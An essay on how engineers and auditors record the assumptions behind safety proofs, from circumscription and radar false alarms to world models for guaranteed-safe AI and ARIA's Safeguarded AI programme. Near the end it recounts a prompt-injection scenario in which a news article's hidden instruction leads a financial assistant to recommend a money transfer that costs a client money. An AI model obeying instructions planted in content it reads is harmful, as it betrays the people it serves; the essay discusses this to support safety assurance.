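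In *Circumscription*, McCarthy imagines giving someone a puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The solver suggests walking to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. After the puzzle-setter rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. On hearing the intended solution, the solver objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

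Most people avoid all this by assuming that nothing unmentioned matters. *Circumscription* turns that habit into a formal rule. Let *A* be the known facts, and let *P*(*x*) mean "*x* prevents the crossing". Write *A*(Φ) for the same facts with another property Φ in place of *P*. For every Φ, the rule permits the inference

*A*(Φ) ∧ ∀*x* (Φ(*x*) → *P*(*x*)) → ∀*x* (*P*(*x*) → Φ(*x*))

If some narrower property Φ fits the facts *A* as well as *P* does, then *P* is no wider than Φ. When *P* is the property of being an obstacle, this means that the only obstacles are those the facts require. If *A* names only a leak, the leak is the only obstacle. That conclusion no longer follows if *A* also names a sea monster, whereas in ordinary logic an extra premise never removes a conclusion.

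Circumscription therefore closes a list precisely, but McCarthy calls the result a conjecture that the stated facts, *A*, include all the relevant ones. The conjecture is safe in a puzzle, which by convention states everything relevant, but no such convention applies to crossing a real river. An auditor who signs off a list of assumptions as complete is making the same conjecture.

### The Moon over Greenland

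On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up signals reflected from the rising Moon. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, writes that officers doubted the warning partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader was in New York. According to *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, it took 15 to 20 minutes to show that the alarm was false.

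Smith argues that a proof of the software would probably not have helped. Engineers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model, and the proof shows that the two agree. Smith would call this *relative consistency* instead of correctness, because the model may still not match the world. No theory covers the relationship between the model and the world. Simulations have the same limit, since engineers build them from models too.

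Every model must also leave things out, or it would be too complicated to use. Traffic lights that detect waiting vehicles by their metal often miss bicycles. A buyer who specifies a refrigerator's temperature, power, price and volume has not ruled out one that flings projectiles when the door opens. The manufacturer relies on the buyer not to run the refrigerator upside down or put a working toaster inside.

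### Impossible, or only impossible to confirm?

Smith writes of "unstated and unstatable assumptions", which suggests that no list could ever be complete, but the examples don't establish that. Hawks, toasters and the Moon are all easy to state once somebody thinks of them, though nobody has a test for whether a list is complete.

In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and David Smith split the qualification problem into three difficulties: the language may be unable to express a condition, there may be too many conditions to write down, or checking them all may take too long. A more general statement can reduce the number of conditions. In their example, a car won't start because there is a potato in its tailpipe. The single rule that an engine can't run with a blocked exhaust also covers snow and rags. But Ginsberg and Smith set aside conditions that the language can't express, such as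 a condition about the Moon in a model that doesn't include the Moon.

General statements also help people look outside the model. Suppose the radar's designers had written "every echo comes from an object close enough to be a missile". They could have written this without thinking of the Moon, and an astronomer might then have rejected it. An extremely general statement, such as "the boat gets across unless something prevents it", makes any list complete, but McCarthy admits that, read literally, it means only that the boat works unless it doesn't.

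Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, defends one such clause. If engineers prove that a system meets its requirement "or the hardware has failed", they at least know to call a hardware engineer and not a programmer when it breaks down. Ladkin also denies that leaving things out must distort a description. "My jacket is red" is true whatever the jacket's size. Similarly, a model of braking can ignore countless facts about the cart, such as its colour, and still include everything relevant to stopping. Ladkin argues that people can even establish that a purely mathematical requirement is right, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small numbers, but accepts that this may not be possible for missile-warning systems or machines that dispense drugs.

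A list of assumptions can be complete for a particular requirement, but a proof inside the model can't show that it is. The developers of seL4 call their list exhaustive, yet admit that their proof doesn't require them to be complete about virtual memory.

Sometimes a list omits an assumption because nobody yet knows enough to state it. McCarthy's *Draft Information in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Lord Kelvin, who calculated the Earth's age from the time a molten planet would need to cool. His answer was 98 million years, later reduced to between 20 and 40 million. McCarthy blames the error on radioactivity, a heat source that Kelvin could not have listed because nobody knew about it until 1896. However, in 1895 Kelvin's former assistant John Perry had disputed a visible assumption, that heat moves through the deep Earth no faster than through surface rock. Geophysicists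 now think this was the larger mistake, but the more famous omission of radioactivity has drawn attention away from it.

### A gap inside 7,000 lines

Readers can miss an assumption even in a written model. Murray and van Oorschot examine a proof by Narges Khakpour's team that programs on an ARM processor can't leak information to one another through registers and memory. The proof uses a processor model of about 7,000 lines, derived from one that its developers had tested extensively against real chips.

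ARM's manual deliberately leaves some behaviour open by marking certain instructions UNPREDICTABLE under some conditions and certain results UNKNOWN. An UNKNOWN value can vary over time and between chips. The model treats UNPREDICTABLE behaviour much like an error and represents every UNKNOWN value by one fixed constant. Murray and van Oorschot are almost certain that no real ARM chip behaves this way, and a reader has to study the definitions closely to notice that the model does.

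The difference probably does no harm to the isolation proof. The manual forbids UNKNOWN values from revealing anything that a program couldn't otherwise read, and the same rule seems meant to cover UNPREDICTABLE behaviour. But a program might read an UNKNOWN value twice and raise an alarm if the readings differ. In the model both readings are the same constant, so an engineer could prove that the alarm never sounds, even though it might sound constantly on a real chip. An auditor therefore has to judge separately, for each property that someone proves with the model, whether the model is accurate enough.

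Murray and van Oorschot suggest that *nondeterminism* might have been more accurate. In a nondeterministic model, an UNKNOWN value may be anything and may differ each time, and a proof has to cover every possibility. The false theorem about the alarm could then no longer be proved. The proof of the isolation theorem could fail too, because the value might be a copy of another program's password. To recover that theorem, the team would have to add the manual's ban on leaks as an explicit assumption. This would take more work, but an auditor could then see that isolation depends on chipmakers obeying the manual.

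### What weaker assumptions cost

An assumption is weaker if it excludes fewer possibilities. It is then more likely to be true, but less follows from it. For the campus shuttle at 8 metres per second, the distance formula gives:

| Weakest braking assumed (m/s²) | Top pedestrian speed assumed (m/s) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 21.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 29.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 42.1 |

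The last row allows for students running on a wet road. But a shuttle that had to keep 42 metres from everyone would hardly move on a busy campus. To keep to the original 15.4 metres, it would have to slow to about 3.6 metres per second. If the engineers assumed no limit on pedestrian speed, no distance would be enough.

A weaker assumption covers causes that nobody has listed. For example, "The brakes slow the shuttle by at least 2 metres per second squared" can remain true on wet leaves or spilled oil, even if nobody thought of them. But the assumption can't cover anything that the model has no variable for.

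With probabilities too, assuming less weakens the guarantee. Suppose each of two sensors misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. An engineer who doesn't want to assume independence can use a *set of probabilities*, here every joint distribution in which each sensor misses one pedestrian in 1,000. In the worst of these, the sensors always fail together, so the engineer can guarantee only that both will miss the same pedestrian at most once in 1,000. McCarthy's objection to probabilities also applies to sets of them. People never include the sea monster among the possible outcomes, so they don't assign it even a low probability.

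Engineers use safety margins to allow for the unexpected. Adding 50% to the shuttle's 15.4 metres gives about 23 metres. That is enough if the shuttle brakes at only 2.6 metres per second squared or if someone runs at 6.6 metres per second, but if both happen, it needs about 35 metres. Because a margin usually has no stated purpose, different people can each rely on the whole of it. It can also disappear without anyone noticing, as the margin for horizontal speed did when Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's guidance software. A weaker assumption gives the same protection as a margin, and an auditor can read what the assumption covers.

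### Restricting where the system runs

The university could keep the stronger assumptions and run the shuttle only on dry roads, but then there would be no service in the rain, when people most want a lift. A person or sensor would also have to recognise when conditions leave the operating domain. If a shower starts halfway round the loop, the shuttle has to stop safely on a wet road, so the engineers still need a safety argument for wet roads.

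A written restriction excludes only what it names. A restriction to "dry roads in daylight" still permits loose gravel. A fence along the route is more effective, because it keeps out runners, cyclists, dogs and most other moving things that nobody listed. Engineers have simplified the familiar lift shaft until a small model nearly fits it. Smith borrows the term *systematic domains* for areas such as warehouse inventories, where the relevant objects and properties are clear in advance. Making the campus more like such a domain means that pedestrians can no longer cross the road where they like, and somebody must maintain the fence.

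### Searching for what nobody has listed

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when no part has failed, such as a camera mistaking a white lorry for bright sky. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for example with long test drives, randomised simulations and reports from vehicles in service.

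The search can't prove that nothing is left, but it can put an upper bound on how often surprises occur. If *n* hours of driving reveal no new hazardous scenario, the rate of such scenarios is below about 3/*n* per hour with 95% confidence, assuming they arise at a constant rate. After 10,000 hours, the bound is about one new scenario per 3,300 hours. To support a rate below one in 10 million hours, the university would need 30 million hours without a surprise. A hundred shuttles running 12 hours a day would take about 68 years to drive that many hours, and the result would apply only if the campus stayed the same throughout.

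Developers can get a rougher estimate sooner with a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 5,000 emergency stops include 60 causes seen only once, the chance that the next stop will have a cause not yet on the list is about 1.2%. The formula doesn't measure how dangerous the missing causes are.

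A method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake can also estimate how many assumptions reviewers have missed. If one reviewer lists 20 assumptions, another independently lists 15 and ten are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The reviewers have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The estimate is probably too low, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious assumptions and overlook the obscure ones. The method also can't count anything that neither reviewer could have known, such as radioactivity in Kelvin's day.

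### Keeping a list of doubts

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby take a different approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for writing assurance cases. As in eliminative argumentation, the team searches for reasons to doubt the argument, here called *defeaters*. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim false, from undercutting ones, which only give a reason to doubt it. For the claim that a drone can fly safely in today's wind, a crash in similar wind would be a rebutting defeater, and having the only wind gauge at ground level would be an undercutting one.

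*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that, under this method, a case is incomplete until the team has either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The team can only do this for defeaters that somebody has raised, so a team that raises few doubts will finish early. One safeguard is to write counter-cases, which argue against the claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) mentions them as a way to reduce confirmation bias. Writing them takes skilled people and time, and the doubts raised may delay a product that turns out to be safe.

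The record of doubts also needs upkeep. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and concludes that developers document defeaters poorly and inconsistently. It proposes a card for each defeater, with 16 documentation criteria, including who raised the doubt, where it applies, what risk remains after any fix and what should cause someone to reopen it. The card also preserves rejected objections, which an auditor might judge differently. So far Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in two case studies but have not tested them with users.

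An undercutting defeater can also record doubt about the list without naming a missing assumption. For the shuttle, it might be "Nobody who has worked on this campus in winter has read the register". The team can resolve that doubt by showing the register to a groundskeeper.

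## What would links have to record for an AI system's world model?

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed-safe AI system fits Jackson and Zave's framework fairly well. The world model supplies the domain assumptions, *W*, and the safety specification is a formal version of the requirement, *R*. The machine specification, *S*, describes which actions the AI may take. The verifier has to show that *W* and *S* together ensure *R*.

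The main difference is that the conclusion can be a probability. In the formal definition, the world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and the sensor readings. The safety specification gives each way of choosing actions a score between 0 and 1, and the verifier calculates or estimates that score. Someone then has to decide which scores are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave the risk criteria to collective deliberation, so the safety specification should link to both an English sentence and a record of who accepted the risk.

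### One buried cable

An imaginary village of a hundred homes gets its electricity through a single buried cable, and an AI system charges the village battery when power is cheap. The requirement is that the cable must never overheat. Its insulation can withstand 90 °C, so the safety specification is *T* ≤ 90, where *T* is the cable's temperature. The world model is

*T* = 15 + 12*I*²

where *I* is the current in hundreds of amps and 15 °C is the warmest that the surrounding soil gets. At 250 amps the formula gives exactly 90 °C. The homes never draw more than 200 amps, so the AI may charge the battery at up to 50.

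The proof is one line of arithmetic, but its clauses are of different kinds and need different links:

| Clause | Kind | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature rise is proportional to *I*² | physical law | valid while the soil stays moist and the cable's resistance stays constant |
| The constant is 12 | fitted parameter | heating test in February, up to 150 amps; best estimate 10.5, upper bound 12 |
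| The cable reaches its final temperature at once | simplification | conservative for *T* ≤ 90, because a real cable warms up slowly |
| The homes draw between 0 and 200 amps | range without probabilities | highest reading in five winters: 171 amps |
| The homes draw at most 20 amps more than a neural network forecasts for the next hour | learned component | no larger error in 1,000 test hours; network version 14 |

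The last clause is an alternative to the one above it.

A physical law needs a link to its range of validity. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that today's best physical theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and suggest that the specification require the system to stay inside those domains. For the cable, the specification would need a clause requiring moist soil, and someone would have to measure the moisture. Without that clause, the law's limits would be recorded, but the verifier would not use them.

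The fitted constant's error bound alone would mislead an auditor. It describes the uncertainty in the February measurements, when the test heated the cable by about 24 °C, but the model uses the same constant to predict a rise of 75 °C. A copper cable that hot has about a fifth more resistance than it had during the test, and prolonged heat dries the soil, which then carries heat away less well. If the constant were 18 in a dry August, the cable would eventually reach 127.5 °C at 250 amps. The entry must include the season and the range of currents so that an auditor can see how far the model extrapolates.

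Sometimes there is no error bound to record. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber hitting the ball, which the developers represented with three extra springs before fitting the simulation to data. The robot beats most people, but nobody has certified how far the springs differ from real rubber. That is acceptable in a game, but anyone who wanted to reuse the model for something dangerous could see from the empty field in the register that it has no certified error bound.

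A simplification needs a link to the reason it is conservative, and that reason holds only for a particular requirement. Assuming that the cable heats up at once is safe when the aim is to stay below 90 °C. But the same formula implies that the cable cools at once, so a technician who used it to decide when a disconnected cable was safe to touch could be burned. Other simplifications aren't conservative at all. Hatfield-Dodds warns in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs about neural networks become irrelevant if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact.

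### The forecast nobody can read

The neural network has millions of internal numbers but no clauses that a person could compare with the world. The only readable statement is about its output, and the evidence for that statement is a test. If the test runs for 1,000 hours without a large error, we can conclude only that such errors occur in less than about 0.3% of hours, or up to 26 hours a year, by the rule used earlier for test drives. This assumes that the test hours were independent, typical of the future and absent from the training data. The link should record these three conditions and the exact version of the network, because the old test doesn't apply once the network is retrained.

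The forecast can also fail because someone changes how the village uses electricity. Suppose the network has learned that demand is low at 2 a.m. and forecasts 90 amps. The AI may then charge the battery at 140 amps, since 90 + 20 + 140 = 250. If the electricity supplier introduces a cheap night rate and a dozen households set their cars to charge at 2 a.m., the cars add 120 amps and the cable carries 350.

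Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why such failures are a general problem. Predictive models learn which things occur together, but a safety argument often depends on what would happen if somebody changed the conditions. Zou, of the University of York, adds that operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints are often not part of the model. For the village, the register would need to record the assumption that prices follow the same pattern as in the training data, and list the supplier's tariff department among the people to ask about it.

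### Ranges and probabilities

Specifying only a range of 0 to 200 amps makes the model nondeterministic. The proof covers every value in the range, so it doesn't need a theory of when people cook or charge their cars. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism for human behaviour because they doubt that a model of people can be both readable and highly accurate. The drawback is that the AI can never charge at more than 50 amps, even at night. The upper limit of 200 amps also needs a justification. The highest current recorded over five winters, 171 amps, is decent evidence until more people buy electric cars, whereas a circuit breaker that cuts the homes off above 200 amps would enforce the limit.

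A probability needs different evidence, namely data on how often something happens. The record should show an auditor which kind of uncertainty each clause expresses, because replacing "anything up to 200 amps" with "usually about 90 amps" adds an assumption, even though it may look like a refinement.

The world model as a whole can also be wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. If each step is an hour and *ε* is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 99.8% for a day but only about 42% for a year.

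They also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period and shutting it down or switching to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Repeating the same proof doesn't make the model more accurate, so reverification helps only if somebody compares the model with new observations in between. *ε* is itself an assumption. Past errors provide some evidence for it, but nobody can calculate from the formula how likely a builder is to lay a hot-water pipe beside the cable.

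### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Several levels use *causal models*, which describe what would happen if someone intervened. The levels also differ in what an auditor could follow a link to:

| Level | World model | What links could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code | nothing, because there are no clauses |
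| 1 | a trained simulator that nobody can read | tests of the whole simulator |
| 2 | a machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | those human-made models |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited | the experts' findings on each clause |
| 4 | models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | the proof, and measurements for any constants |
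| 5 | none; the specification must hold in every possible world | nothing, because there are no assumptions about the world |

One system can mix levels, with stricter models for its engineered parts than for people. In the village, the cable formula could reach Level 3 while the forecast stays at Level 1. If the charging rule uses the forecast, the guarantee is no better than the forecast's test results, however carefully experts have audited the formula. Level 4 would still require measurements, since no law of physics determines how wet the soil is. Level 5 is impossible here, because no charging rule can keep the cable cool in a world where the ground is on fire.

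### Too much world to model

Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality well enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on *threat modelling*, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. In the village, that question might well prompt someone to mention the hot-water pipe, but the formula would not.

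Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the most serious AI threats involve people and other living things, which nobody can model precisely. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an artificially simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Precise models also need precise starting data, and a scan of a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, the developers couldn't tell whose minds to model, because a user might post the answer online, put it in a speech or email it to anyone.

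*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes three main replies. The first is that a model can be accurate without being exact. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" may be true and sufficient for safety, and one can establish it without complete data about the starting conditions. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins would help it enter human cells through any of their surface proteins. This requires a model of only a tiny patch of cell membrane, not a whole body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that errs on the side of safety.

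This simplification answers the demand for a simulated body, but it introduces new assumptions. The check needs a complete list of the surface proteins. It also covers only viruses that enter cells by themselves, but Dickson had mentioned that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. A trace link should connect the simplification to the narrower claim "this virus cannot infect a human", not to "this DNA is harmless".

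The second reply concedes that the approach has a limited scope. It suits fields with solid science and without chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but is not promising for chatbots. Dalrymple and colleagues had listed a medical adviser with a world model of the human body among their examples, and it is doubtful whether that falls within the narrower scope.

The third reply, also made by Dalrymple and colleagues, is that other approaches rest on assumptions too but leave them unwritten. That is a fair comparison with present practice. A developer who only tests a chatbot assumes that its users will resemble the testers, and may never record this. But the comparison leaves open Hatfield-Dodds's question about how to spend limited time, and a written list of assumptions helps only if somebody checks it. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry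 out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but an auditor needs a model with clauses, and the AI's own model could be as unreadable as the village forecast.

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, a problem that links could help with. The defenders would use cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. This works well for software, but for the village, somebody must also confirm that the contractor laid the type of cable in the model, so the entry needs an installation record or a photograph of the open trench.

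### When an AI writes the model

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but much less with modelling and specification. AI has since advanced so quickly that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) cancelled plans to develop specialised AI systems for its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme's director expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

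Reviewers may become the bottleneck. Suppose an AI extends the village model to a region with 10,000 cables and five entries for each. At ten minutes an entry, one person would need about five years of full-time work to review all 50,000, and the AI could revise them all the following week. If a reviewer checks 300 random entries and finds no faults, the fault rate is probably below 1%, but that still allows up to 500 faults across the whole model.

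Links can reduce this work if they show which entries share a justification. The reason for ignoring slow warming is the same for every cable, so an expert can check it once, but with particular care, because an error would affect all 10,000. Reviewers can then concentrate on the cables that differ, such as those in sandy soil or those whose fitted constants come from the mildest tests.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends against fully automating the modelling, since the model could then inherit an AI's mistakes or misaligned aims. It proposes that narrow AI systems assist human experts, and that people should ideally be able to audit the whole model. The links need the same protection, because if one AI writes a clause, picks the evidence and summarises it, the clause, evidence and summary may agree due to a shared mistake. The record should name the AI version that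 proposed each clause and the person who approved it, and link to the original measurements instead of a summary.

### Tools and proposals in 2026

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, puts the auditor's problem clearly. As proofs grow, what people must trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA moved £18 million from the cancelled work to the programme's tools, which are meant to do several things that this kind of audit needs:

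- let a model combine probabilities with uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability
- keep every version of a model, including abandoned attempts, so that reviewers can trace where a choice came from
- look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions
- compare incoming observations with the model while the system runs

These are goals, and the thesis reports no trials with auditors. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, theory teams are defining languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates, in a form that supports version control. The planned database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof. Ammann suggests that complex scientific models may have to be checked for consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check would miss an error that all parts of a model share.

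The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is starting with cybersecurity. In 2025 its leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for internet connections, such as those between parts of a power grid. Energy planning and other physical applications are to follow as the tools mature. This order makes sense because much of what a firewall handles is data in formats that people have defined, but the first results will therefore show little about how to audit assumptions about soil or people.

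*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026), from York, proposes a world model designed from the start for safety arguments. The model combines logical constraints, probabilities and causes in a form that people can read and a machine can check, and it describes the conditions under which a system can operate safely. Engineers can then trace a hazard through its causes to the safety requirements derived from it. In such a model, the village's electricity price could be an explicit cause of night-time demand, so a reviewer of the new tariff would see that it affects the cable. The paper's examples come from autonomous driving.

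*The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) starts from the rules that AI agents must follow. In one of its scenarios, an assistant at a financial firm summarises a news article containing a hidden instruction to recommend a money transfer. The assistant drafts an email with that advice, a busy manager sends it, and the client loses the money. Although the logs recorded the assistant's reasoning, nobody had written a rule that news may inform a summary but must not produce recommendations.

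Kumar and Jha propose that every decision to allow or block an action be traceable to the version of the specification, the clause and the authority responsible. Their sample specification for a medical assistant names a clinical safety committee as its authority, requires two officials to approve changes and sets a seven-year retention period for audit records. They are building a prototype, CARMA, for agents that load data into company databases. It already has versioned specifications and an audit log linked to them, but they have not yet tested any of its components empirically.

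Such a record would show which rule was in force, which is often hard to establish after an accident. It covers assumptions about the world less well. The sample specification includes a section on what attackers might do, but the format has no field for the assumption that a patient's allergy list is complete. One clause blocks any drug that conflicts with the listed allergies. If nobody entered the patient's penicillin allergy, the assistant can recommend penicillin, and the audit record will correctly show that it followed the clause.

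An audit record for the village would therefore need the versions of both the world model and the rule. To find out why the AI charged the battery at 140 amps at 2 a.m., an investigator would need the forecast, the network that made it, the fitted constant and the tariff assumption, all as they stood that night.
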